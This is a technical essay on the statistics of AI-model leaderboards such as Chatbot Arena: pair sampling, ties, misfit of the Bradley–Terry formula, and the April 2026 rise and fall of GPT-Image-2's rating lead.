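*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical audit of Chatbot Arena, counted 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing without announcing it, compared with the 47 it officially listed as retired. The paper also simulated 2,000 votes among seven models. The fitted ratings put the models in their true order when any two could meet, but put four of the seven in the wrong place when each could meet only a few others.

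That simulation is harsher than ordinary retirement, because a retired model's old votes can stay in the fit. The link keeps the precision it had at retirement, since the pair gets no new votes. A link across a 400-point gap has a standard error of 11 points with 3,000 votes, which is good enough for most purposes, but 60 points with 100 votes.

### How Arena chooses pairs

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS proposed a rule for choosing pairs automatically, known as active sampling. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to

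√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance of its results. The difference is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about the pair's win rate. The rule therefore favours pairs with few votes and unpredictable outcomes. If v is p(1 − p), a pair 800 points apart comes up about a fifth as often as an even pair with the same number of votes. It then falls behind in votes, which raises its chances again, and in the long run it gets about half as many votes as the even pair.

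LMSYS tested the rule on votes simulated from the ratings of real models. Estimating the win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairing, or 54% more. Estimating the ratings took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing, or only 5% more.

The ratings gained less, which makes sense because the rule targets win rates. A lopsided pair's win rate is easy to measure, but near 99%, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated rating gap by about 175 points.

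*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* adapts the rule to narrow the margin of one chosen model. It considers only pairs that include that model and replaces v with the variance of the fitted gap. This version does not account for how lopsided the next vote will be, so it may pick a very weak opponent because the gap is so uncertain, even though a vote on that pair would give almost no information. The paper compares this rule with its own method, which predicts how much each possible vote would narrow the chosen model's margin. This prediction is a much better basis for choosing pairs when the model is dominant.

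It is unclear how far Arena ever used the 2024 rule. LMSYS wrote at the time that it was already concentrating votes on models of similar strength. A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported no evidence that the rule was in use. It found that the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka's. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

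The May 2025 policy set fixed sampling weights. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and usually 1 after that, while the top ten had a weight of 3. The top-ten weight probably helped measure the leaders as well. On a board of 100 established models, if the site draws opponents in proportion to their weights, a top-ten model meets another top-ten model in 23% of its votes, compared with 9% under uniform sampling. These extra matches are useful when the top ten are close in strength, but they do little to measure a leader 800 points ahead of second place.

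By April 2026, Arena said it typically sampled models uniformly but sampled new and leading models more often. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps uniform sampling as the norm and mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two random models. None of these later policies mentions choosing opponents by how close they are in strength.

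Arena also states that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, without such an adjustment, the pairs that meet most often have more influence on the fit if the formula is wrong. If the formula is right, though, reweighting can undo the benefit of a good schedule.

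Suppose again that A, M and B are spaced 400 points apart, with 480 votes on A against M, 480 on M against B, and 40 on A against B. An ordinary fit measures the gap from A to B with a standard error of 39 points. If the fit instead gives each pair the same total weight, each direct vote between A and B counts twelve times as much as any other vote, and the standard error rises to 62 points. Putting all 1,000 votes on A against B would give a standard error of 55 points. A leaderboard that gives every pair the same total weight should therefore avoid leaving any pair with only a handful of votes, even a pair hardly worth comparing.

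Other researchers choose the prompts as well as the models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a language model to pick prompts that should show in fewer comparisons which of two models is better, and builds the ranking by sorting. This can save many votes when models are closely matched. When one model is dominant, the order is already clear, and picking prompts on which it is more likely to lose would measure the gap on those prompts rather than on the leaderboard's usual ones.

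### One shared baseline

Some benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard, avoid the question of pairings by comparing every model with the same baseline model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used a setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline. An AI judge wrote its own answer to each prompt, then rated the two models' answers twice on a five-point scale, with their order swapped the second time.

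Comparing every model with a single baseline is attractive because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of models instead of its square, as *Language Model Council* (2024) points out. Arena-Hard originally used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its baseline, and the similar benchmark AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo.

The design fails when models beat the baseline nearly every time. Suppose two models are 50 points apart and each answers 750 prompts against the baseline:

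| Weaker model's lead over the baseline | Win rates of the two models | Extra wins for the better model | Standard error of the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% and 57.1% | 54 | 18 |
| 400 | 90.9% and 93.0% | 16 | 33 |
| 800 | 99.0% and 99.3% | 2 | 98 |

In the last row, the better model's advantage is about two prompts out of 750, which one or two careless verdicts could erase. Comparing the two models directly on the same prompts would give a standard error of 13 points in every row, with half as many judgments.

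Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used real answers to test how the choice of baseline affects rankings. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of more than 866,000 comparisons. They then took each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only comparisons with it, and checked how closely each ranking matched the one from all pairs.

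The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the baseline, but 0.818 with OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, and 0.827 with Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts couldn't help rank the rest.

They also measured the share of prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the same baseline, since only those prompts help to separate the models. The share averaged 61% with o3 Mini as the baseline and 45% with o3. They calculated that a benchmark needs 617 such prompts to reliably detect a small difference, where the better model comes out ahead on 55% of them. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

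Those shares are fairly high because the judge's five-point scale also separates clear wins from slight ones. If the judge recorded only wins and losses, two models that each have a win rate of p would get different verdicts on 2p(1 − p) of the prompts, assuming their results are independent. At a 99% win rate that is about 2%, so a benchmark would need about 31,000 prompts to yield 617 useful ones.

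Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer. For a full leaderboard, they advise using a mid-ranked model as the baseline and running a small trial first. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the worst baselines. They also warn that stronger baselines are needed as the tested models improve.

When one model dominates, no single baseline works well for the whole leaderboard. It will either lose to the leader nearly every time or beat everything else, depending on which it is closer to in strength. *Language Model Council* suggests using several reference models. Two would be enough to link the leader to the other models, with one near the middle of those models, the second between them and the leader, and many comparisons between the two.

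## Why the gap changes with the pairings when the formula does not fit

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A beats C 90% of the time. If voters actually prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no three ratings can reproduce all three win rates, a problem statisticians call misspecification. The leaderboard still reports three ratings, but A's lead over C depends on how often each pair met.

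### A compromise between win rates

Write q_ij for the share of all votes that go to models i and j, P_ij for the true rate at which i beats j, and p_ij for the rate that the fitted ratings predict. As votes accumulate, the fit approaches the ratings that satisfy, for every model i,

sum over j of q_ij × (P_ij − p_ij) = 0

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) derive this equation in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. It is the rule that expected wins equal observed wins, written for an unlimited number of votes. If the formula is right, the true strengths make every bracket zero, and the pairing shares q_ij don't affect the fit. If the formula is wrong, some brackets stay positive and others negative, and the fit makes them cancel when weighted by q_ij. Pairs that meet often therefore get predicted win rates close to their real ones, and pairs that never meet have no influence on the fit.

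In the example, A–B and B–C have the same win rate. If they also get equal numbers of votes, B sits exactly halfway between A and C, and one unknown is left, the gap d between neighbours. With equal votes on all three pairs, A's equation becomes

(0.75 − p(d)) + (0.80 − p(2d)) = 0

where p(d) is the predicted win rate at a gap of d. The solution is d = 0.858, which puts A 298 points above C. The fit then predicts that A beats B 70% of the time, which is too low, and that A beats C 85% of the time, which is too high. Other pairing shares give other leads:

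| Share of votes on A against C | A's lead over C | Predicted win rate for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 382 | 90% |
| 10% | 349 | 88% |
| 33% | 298 | 85% |
| 50% | 276 | 83% |
| 80% | 251 | 81% |
| 100% | 241 | 80% |

A's estimated lead depends on the pairings, however many votes are collected. With 30,000 votes, the lead is 298 ± 7 if all pairs get equal votes and 382 ± 9 if only neighbours are compared. With 3 million votes, both margins of error fall below one point, but the two leads are still more than 80 points apart. The sandwich interval doesn't account for this difference either, because it covers only the compromise the fit reaches for one particular set of pairings.

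If A and C never meet, the fitted ratings reproduce both recorded win rates exactly, so checking their predictions against those votes would not reveal the misfit.

Tang, Wang and Jin give an example in which this reverses the order of two players. Their five players are ranked so that a stronger player always does at least as well as a weaker one against any given opponent. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. Player 2 plays player 4 and wins 70% of the time, while player 3 plays player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Players 4 and 5 also play each other and are almost level. The fit therefore puts player 3 about 644 points above player 2 and predicts that player 3 would win 98% of their games, when it would lose most of them.

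Bootstrap intervals made this worse, because they would lead a reader to conclude that player 3 was clearly stronger than player 2. In a sample of 10,000 games, the interval for player 2's lead over player 5 was 125 to 203 points, while the interval for player 3's lead over player 5 was 726 to 813 points.

Tang, Wang and Jin prove that when every pair meets equally often, the fit ranks players by their average win rate, which is the correct order in games like this one. Their result guarantees only the order. In the example with A, B and C, every row of the table that includes B has the models in the right order, but A's lead still varies by more than 100 points.

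### Why large gaps misfit most

Suppose 10% of the votes on every pair are coin flips from visitors who click without reading. A true win rate of p then shows up as 0.9p + 0.05, which is at most 95%. The gap measured directly between two models therefore can't exceed about 512 points, however strong the leader is.

The same noise does much less damage between closely matched models. A true gap of 200 points means a 76.0% win rate, which the noise lowers to 73.4%, or 176 points. A chain of such links keeps most of a large gap, while direct votes lose much of it:

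| True gap | Recorded win rate | Gap from direct votes | Gap through 200-point links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73.4% | 176 | 176 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 327 | 352 |
| 800 | 94.1% | 481 | 704 |
| 1,200 | 94.9% | 508 | 1,057 |

A leaderboard usually combines direct votes and chains. If five models are spaced 200 points apart and all ten pairs get equal votes, the fit puts the first model 613 points above the last. The true gap of 800 points can appear as 481, 613 or 704, depending only on how the votes are divided among the pairs.

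The ceiling depends on how many votes are random. It is 636 points if 5% of votes are random, 798 if 2% are, and 920 if 1% are. Arena's filter for arbitrary voters should raise the ceiling, but nobody outside the company knows how many random votes get through. If a model wins 99% of a large number of votes against an opponent, though, at most about 2% of the votes on that pair could have been random.

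Chains of close models, which looked best for precision, also come closest to the true gap if careless clicking causes the misfit. The chain's 704 points is then a fair estimate of the gap among people who read the answers. But if A beats C only 80% of the time because C is good at the things A is bad at, the chain's figure of 382 points predicts a 90% win rate that no group of voters would produce. Votes between neighbours look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires direct votes between the distant models or some way of identifying the careless voters.

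### Ties and easy prompts

Ties can limit a gap just as coin flips do. If 35% of votes are ties regardless of the models' strengths, and each tie counts as half a win, a model can score at most 82.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 269 points. If one model leads another by 800 points when we leave out ties, then with ties counted we would measure a gap of 262 points from direct votes and 488 points from a chain of four equal links.

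*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties were only slightly less likely between models with very different ratings, so ties still matter in those pairings. The paper analyzed 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. In the tenth of votes with the widest rating differences, ties were 4% to 11% less likely than usual. In the other votes, the rating difference hardly affected the chance of a tie.

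The prompt was a better predictor of ties. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Prompts graded 0 for difficulty were 1.37 times as likely to produce a tie, and those graded 0 for subjectivity were 1.35 times as likely. This is probably because almost any model can answer a very easy question, and two competent models have little room to differ on a question with one right answer.

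Some prompts can't show a dominant model's advantage because every model answers them well. If most of the visitors' prompts are like this, even a huge improvement on hard problems will produce a modest rating gap. A category restricted to hard prompts could show a much larger gap between the same two models, without either figure being wrong.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring ties in four online rating systems, using three datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Each system predicted every vote before its result was used to update the ratings. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a tie improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, averaged over the datasets, even though the systems still had to predict the ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the benefit did not come merely from making fewer updates.

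These gains are small, and they come from updating ratings after each comparison instead of using Arena's batch fit. But how ties are counted can change a large gap substantially. If a model has 60 wins, 35 ties and 5 losses against one opponent, its lead is 215 points when ties count as half-wins and 432 when they are dropped.

Davidson's formula for ties does not solve this problem, because it assumes that ties become rarer as the gap widens. If equal models tie 35% of the time, it predicts a tie rate of 24% when the stronger model's odds of winning a decided vote are 10 to 1, and 10% when they are 100 to 1. The tie rate on Chatbot Arena falls much less steeply. Rao and Kupper's older formula makes the same kind of assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of more than 10% on the ties when each formula is fitted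 to 1.37 million Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties.

One remedy gives each model extra tie parameters, so that some pairs can tie more often than others for reasons unrelated to the gap. This improved the fit to the votes used for fitting by a large factor, but the improvement on new votes was smaller, and adding too many parameters removed nearly all of it. On a tenth of the data held back for testing, the typical error in a pair's number of ties was 67 votes with the original Rao–Kupper formula, 32 with ten extra parameters per model, and 66 with twenty.

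### Cycles, copies and unusual strengths

Noise and ties compress gaps without changing who beats whom. Other kinds of misfit can change the order.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a game with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 easily. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If each pair plays the same number of games, player 2 has the higher average win rate, so the Elo fit puts it about 77 points above player 1, even though player 1 beats both opponents.

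If player 1 beats both opponents at a rate of γ and player 2 beats player 3 at a rate of δ, player 2 has the highest average win rate whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. At γ = 0.55, a δ of just over 0.65 is enough. Once γ passes two thirds, no value of δ can put player 2 first. A model that wins nearly every comparison therefore cannot lose first place this way when all pairs meet equally often, but the same mechanism can still change the size of its lead.

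Cycles are harder for the formula because no ranking is correct. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each of three players beats the next 75% of the time, equal pairing gives all three the same rating. That is a sensible average, but it implies that every game is even. Adding more scissors players raises rock's rating, as *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) notes. With eight scissors players instead of one, and equal votes on every pair, rock leads paper by 260 points. The fit gives rock an 82% chance of beating paper, but rock wins only 25% of those games.

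*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that adding agents with similar, though not identical, results can quickly increase Elo's prediction errors. AI leaderboards have many such near-copies, including successive versions of one model and the same model at several effort settings.

Copies of a model can change the gap even without a cycle. In the earlier example with A, B and C, where every pair gets the same number of votes, suppose B's developer lists eight more models that perform just like B. Voters' opinions of A and C stay the same, but A's lead over C rises from 298 points to 363 because a larger share of A's and C's votes now comes from comparisons with B or its copies.

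Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The predicted log-odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies, so two pairs with the same difference in strength can have different win rates. This model can fit the three-player game above. It would also suit a leaderboard with a strong but erratic model, although readers could no longer tell from a single ranked list by how much one model is expected to beat another.

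One experiment measured how much cycles worsen Elo's predictions by mixing an artificial game that follows the Elo formula with a purely cyclic one and hiding 20% of the match-ups. With no cyclic part, Elo predicted the hidden win rates almost perfectly. Its typical error rose to about 10 percentage points when a quarter of the mixture was cyclic, and to about 19 when half was. An error of 10 points is tolerable around a 50% win rate, where it changes the gap by about 70 rating points, but it makes the formula useless near 99%.

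### How badly Arena's votes misfit

The formula does not fit Arena's votes exactly, but the average misfit appears to be small.

Tang, Wang and Jin tested the formula on 1.49 million votes covering 129 models, along with seven datasets from games such as chess and tennis. They split each dataset in half at random and used the first half to build two extra predictors. If the formula is right, these predictors should add nothing useful about any pair beyond the ratings fitted to the second half. The predictors helped in all eight datasets, by more than chance would explain.

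Elo's misfit was harder to detect in Arena's votes than in most of the other datasets. Predictors based on ratings from the first half of the votes showed no clear misfit, and only predictors designed to pick up cycles revealed it. The researchers also compared plain Elo with a richer system that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. Arena had over 23,000 votes per model, which should have been enough for the richer system to show an advantage, but its average prediction penalty was 0.6611, compared with 0.6607 for Elo (lower is better).

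Ameli and colleagues found much the same. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for correlations between models' performances, which increased the number of parameters from 129 to 645. The typical error on held-back wins and losses fell only from 27.4 votes per pair to 27.1. They fitted 30 variants in all, with different treatments of ties and correlations. Any two variants put at least 98% of pairs of models in the same order, and the rankings varied least at the top.

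This is good evidence that Arena's rankings don't depend much on the formula, but weaker evidence about large gaps. The comparisons average over votes, and very lopsided pairs contributed little to those averages because stronger models tended to meet stronger opponents (the correlation between the two models' ratings in a vote was 0.37). Also, the order of the models can stay the same while the distances between them change. A leader could be first in all 30 variants with a lead of 250 points in some and 400 in others.

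A better test would compare recorded and predicted win rates for the pairs with the widest fitted gaps. If noise or ties are limiting the leader's score, the leader will win less often than predicted against the weakest models and more often against models ranked near it. The test needs enough votes on lopsided pairs, and a leaderboard that schedules only close match-ups won't have them.

### The dispute over unequal sampling

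*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought some of these questions to wide attention in April 2025. It argues that the Bradley–Terry fit needs representative comparisons, constant conditions and a well-connected set of match-ups, and that Chatbot Arena undermined all three by sampling models unevenly and retiring some without announcement. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

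Uneven sampling does not bias the fit if the formula is right, so the criticism depends on the formula being wrong. The audit's simulation of retired models shows how that could happen.

The simulation has four models and two kinds of task. The models' relative strengths depend on the task. For example, B beats D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 votes come mostly from the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. If D leaves halfway through, the fit ranks A and D lower and B and C higher than it does when all four models stay to the end.

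This simulation uses extreme win rates, so it shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how much it has changed Arena's. Arena's prompts did change, though, and according to the audit, the share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

A smaller change could still move a large gap. Suppose a surviving model beat an old one 60% of the time before the old one was retired, but would beat it 90% of the time on today's harder prompts. A new leader beats the survivor 75% of the time. The leaderboard puts the leader 261 points above the old model, because the only votes between the survivor and the old model date from before the retirement. New votes between those two on today's prompts would raise the gap to 573 points. Gaps between the newest and oldest models on the text board depend on many such old comparisons, so they partly measure performance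 on prompts that people no longer send.

In the audit's other simulation, sparse match-ups put four of seven models in the wrong place. That simulation drew its results from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, so misfit can't explain the errors. They must come from pairs of models that were never compared or from too few votes on the pairs that were.

The audit also criticizes private testing, where a company tries several versions of a model and publishes only the best. It simulates this by drawing variants from a distribution with a mean rating of 1,200. It reports a benefit of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and these figures can't both be right.

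Arena replied that the spread of that distribution was arbitrary and that the figures had nothing to do with its platform. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the benefit fades as new votes come in. That estimate looks right for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, and a tie rate of 35% would reduce that to between 11 and 12. If the variants differ in quality, the company gains more, but it also publishes a better model.

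The two sides also disagreed about an experiment on the live site. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable.

After Arena's reply, the claim of a 100-point boost from private testing no longer holds, at least for models of equal quality. The claim that training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate holds only on Arena-Hard, because the audit never measured the effect on Arena itself. Arena also objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data, since its own figure was 40.9%. The revised audit reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public weights but less open terms, or 38.6% in total, so most of that disagreement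 was about which models count as open.

The criticisms relevant to rating gaps held up better. Arena confirmed that it samples the best models more often and promised to mark retired models clearly. It did not dispute the simulations of retirement or sparse match-ups. Neither side estimated how many points unequal sampling had added to or taken from any model's rating. Refitting the ratings to the same votes under several pairing weights would measure this directly for pairs of models that have been compared with each other.

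### Reweighting the pairs

A leaderboard can change the pairing shares after the fact by reweighting the votes. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS defined a model's true score as the one it would get if all pairs met equally often. To estimate that score from votes spread unevenly across pairs, it divided each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

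Suppose the site gives 45% of its votes to A against B, 45% to B against C and 10% to A against C. The ordinary fit puts A 349 points above C. If each vote is instead weighted by the inverse of its pair's share, a vote between A and C counts 4.5 times as much as any other, and the lead becomes 298 points. The weighted lead will still converge to 298 if the site later changes how often it samples each pair. This stability is useful, but heavy weights on rare pairs can make the estimate of a large gap less precise.

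Weighting can't make up for pairs that have never met. If A and C never meet, the lead stays at 382. In the data that Ameli and colleagues used, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs (42%) had ever met. Such a leaderboard can give equal weight to the pairs that have met, but which pairs those are depends on its past decisions about sampling and retirement.

When LMArena announced Arena-Rank, it said the newer reweighting was meant to provide "fair treatment of models for which we have fewer battles", but it didn't give an equation for the weights. Arena claims that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased, which is true only in the sense that they are unbiased estimates of what the fit would give under the chosen distribution of pairings. When the rating formula is wrong, changing that distribution changes the correct scores.

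Any weighting is therefore a decision about which opponents should count. Even equal weight for every pair gives a developer with nine similar models nine times the influence of a developer with one, which is how the eight copies of B added 65 points to A's lead over C. Weighting pairs by how often people choose between those models in practice would give the 2023 models almost no weight, while weighting neighbours most heavily would favour the long chains that make large gaps look largest.

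*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, a method meant to decide how much each opponent counts without leaving the choice to people. It uses a game in which two players each pick a model and score according to how well their pick does against the other's. The best mixed strategy in this game sets each opponent's weight. Copies of a model share the weight that a single one would have had, so in the rock-paper-scissors example the eight scissors players together get one third, and rock gains nothing from there being eight of them.

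Nash averaging solves the problem of copies, but it does not help with a dominant model. If one model beats every other, the best strategy is always to pick it, so it gets all the weight. Every other model is then judged only on its record against the leader, and using the strongest model as the sole baseline was among the worst choices in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests.

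## The record lead of GPT-Image-2 in April 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI and Google took turns leading Arena's text-to-image board. Arena (2026) described the margin between them as tight, with the rest of the field clustered below 1,200. The top four models were within 23 points of each other on the board for photorealistic images that Arena published on 9 April.

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 joined the leaderboard on 21 April with 1,512 points, 242 more than Google's Nano Banana 2. Arena (2026) said on X that this was the largest gap it had seen. GPT-Image-2 also took first place in both image-editing rankings, with 1,513 points and a 125-point lead for edits to a single image, and 1,464 points and a 90-point lead for edits that use several images.

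These leads predict win rates of 80%, 67% and 63% against the runners-up. Even the record lead is far too small for a penalty or a solver's settings to determine the rating. Within six weeks, GPT-Image-2's text-to-image lead over Nano Banana 2 had fallen by more than half.

### The reported 93% win rate

Some websites reported second-hand that GPT-Image-2 had won 93% of its blind comparisons and Nano Banana 2 had won 67%, but Arena's announcement contains neither figure. BestHub's *GPT-Image-2 Shows Near-Perfect Chinese Text Rendering and Dominates Arena.ai Rankings* says a score of 1,512 "translates to" a 93% win rate. aichemist-vaults' *GPT Image 2 Dominance (93% Pairwise Win Rate)* attributes both percentages to the commentator Nate B. Jones and labels the claim "unsupported externally".

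A model's score alone doesn't determine its win rate, which also depends on the opponent. A 93% win rate implies an opponent 449 points weaker, which for GPT-Image-2 means a model at 1,063. By the same calculation, Nano Banana 2's 67% implies an opponent at 1,147. No single opponent gives both figures, so if they are real, they are probably averages over many opponents. Companies do publish such averages. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* reports its model's win rates against the whole field.

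The reported win rates, 93% for GPT-Image-2 and 67% for Nano Banana 2, are close to what the ratings predict but don't match. Arena's board of 3 June has 55 models that, going by its changelog, were there before GPT-Image-2. If a model rated 1,512 met each of them equally often, the formula predicts it would win 91% of its votes. Nano Banana 2 would win 72% against the same field, with GPT-Image-2 replacing it. GPT-Image-2 would average 93% only if it never faced the 17 strongest of the 55 models. Unequal pairing could explain the difference, and so could a mistake in the reports.

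Either way, the 93% average is a poor measure of how GPT-Image-2 does against its nearest rival. Twenty of the 55 models scored 1,063 or lower, and easy wins against them raise the average.

To say more, we would need the number of wins, losses and ties for each pair of models, but Arena's announcement gave no vote counts, not even a total. April's scores predict that GPT-Image-2 would beat Nano Banana 2 80% of the time, while June's predict 66%. About 100 direct votes between the two would usually be enough to distinguish these rates. The counts against weaker models would show whether GPT-Image-2 beat them as often as its rating implied.

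### The update of 5 May

Two weeks after the launch, Arena logged an update to GPT-Image-2's score, which it said now "reflects performance across Arena's full user base". The entry gives neither the old score nor the new one. The nearest later board that shows the effect is the one Arena published on 3 June, and two from the autumn show what happened afterwards:

| Board | GPT-Image-2's score | Votes | Rank |
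|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 1,512 | not given | 1 |
| 3 June | 1,384 ± 6 | 44,141 | 1 |
| End of October | 1,381 ± 4 | 103,385 | 3 |
| Mid-November | 1,382 ± 4 | 110,696 | 5 |

GPT-Image-2's score fell by 128 points between April and June, while the score of Google's best model barely changed, from 1,270 to 1,269. The drop was therefore specific to GPT-Image-2, not a shift in all the leaderboard's scores, which would have left the gaps unchanged. Its lead over Google's model fell from 242 points to 115. By June a new model, Reve 2.0, had taken second place with 1,280 points. GPT-Image-2 led it by 104 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 65%.

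The change is less dramatic when measured in votes. Against the 55 older models, a score of 1,512 implies about 89 losses in 1,000 votes, and a score of 1,384 implies about 167.

Arena's phrase "full user base" suggests that the April score came from only some of its users, though Arena doesn't say which. This is plausible under Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, which lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, including several variants of the same model. Each test runs until the rating stabilizes, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If the company then releases the model, Arena can publish the score but marks it "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't specify how many.

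Arena introduced the preliminary label in September 2025, after the dispute over private testing. Until then, it listed models tested before release once they had received 2,000 votes since testing began, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Arena published GPT-Image-2's score within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, so it had probably collected many of the votes earlier, during an anonymous test. Neither the announcement on X nor the changelog indicates whether the score of 1,512 was preliminary. Anyone who read only the X announcement would have had no reason to expect a large correction.

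The scores since June suggest that few of the April votes stayed in the fit after the update. If a quarter of the 44,141 votes in June had come from voters who rated the model at the April level, newer votes would have diluted them, and the score should have fallen by roughly another 25 points by November, but it fell by two. Arena has replaced early votes for at least one other model, Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, it recalculated that model's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after the model first appeared.

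### What could have caused the drop

Chance alone doesn't explain the drop. With the minimum of 1,000 votes against these opponents, a model rated 1,512 would have a margin of error of about ±37 points. Picking the best of several variants doesn't explain it either. If OpenAI had tested 50 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the luckiest would have scored about 42 points too high, a third of the drop.

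A change to the fit is also unlikely. Arena's changelog lists no method changes for the image boards between 21 April and 5 May, and a new fit would probably have changed Google's score too.

Ten models joined the leaderboard between GPT-Image-2's launch and 3 June. New opponents can change a model's rating when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit, but the effect would have to be implausibly large to explain GPT-Image-2's fall to 1,384. If it still beat the older models as often as in April, and 15% of its votes were against the newcomers, its win rate against them would have had to be only about 30%, even though they all ended up at least 100 points below it.

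That leaves the model itself, the prompts and the voters.

Arena's log lists GPT-Image-2 at the same "medium" setting in April and May, but the version tested anonymously may have differed from the one OpenAI released. When a company previews a model on Arena under its own name, Arena requires written confirmation that the previewed and released versions are identical, but its steps for anonymous tests don't mention this requirement.

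The prompts may have changed too, because Arena's users write their own and a different group of users would ask for different images. But the subject of the prompts was probably not the main cause. In November, GPT-Image-2 led Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 by 129 points on the overall board, 99 on the Art board and 114 on the board for another category. The lead varied by at most 30 points across these boards. These comparisons don't cover differences in the prompts' language, length or difficulty.

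Arena attributes the result to the voters. This is the most likely explanation, but the public data can't confirm it, because the early users brought both their own tastes and their own prompts. Separating the two effects would require showing later users images made from the early prompts. If Arena published the votes with dates, anonymous user codes and prompts, outsiders could at least compare similar prompts before and after the launch.

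### A second image board

Artificial Analysis runs a rival board, the *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with the same kind of blind comparison. In June 2026, GPT Image 2 ranked first there with 1,339 points from 11,488 comparisons. It led the runner-up by 74 points, which implies an expected win rate of about 60% against that model.

Comparing leads over second place is slightly unfair because the two boards had different runners-up, but both listed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-Image-1.5. GPT-Image-2 led it by 142 points on Arena and 74 on Artificial Analysis, which correspond to win rates of 69% and 60%. Both scores are based on more than 10,000 comparisons, so the difference between the two leads is too large to be chance.

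The settings don't easily explain the difference between the two leads. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 2 at "high" and Arena tested it at "medium", so we would expect the larger lead on Artificial Analysis. The boards also had different voters, prompts and rosters, and we can't tell from a single pair of scores how much each contributed.

Later changes at Artificial Analysis better show how much such choices matter. In June it described its voters as users of its public arena. By autumn, the ratings on its image-editing board came from a panel recruited through the survey company Prolific, plus public votes from before 2026. For text-to-image, its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a pool of screened private evaluators who judge images made from a curated set of English prompts and get short hints on what to look for.

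The September edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000 points, as the current method does. That alone would move every score by the same amount, but the gaps changed as well:

| GPT Image 2's lead over | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 74 | 66 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 84 | 47 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 74 | 151 |
| Cosmos3-Super (agentic) | 109 | 178 |
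| ERNIE Image | 172 | 258 |

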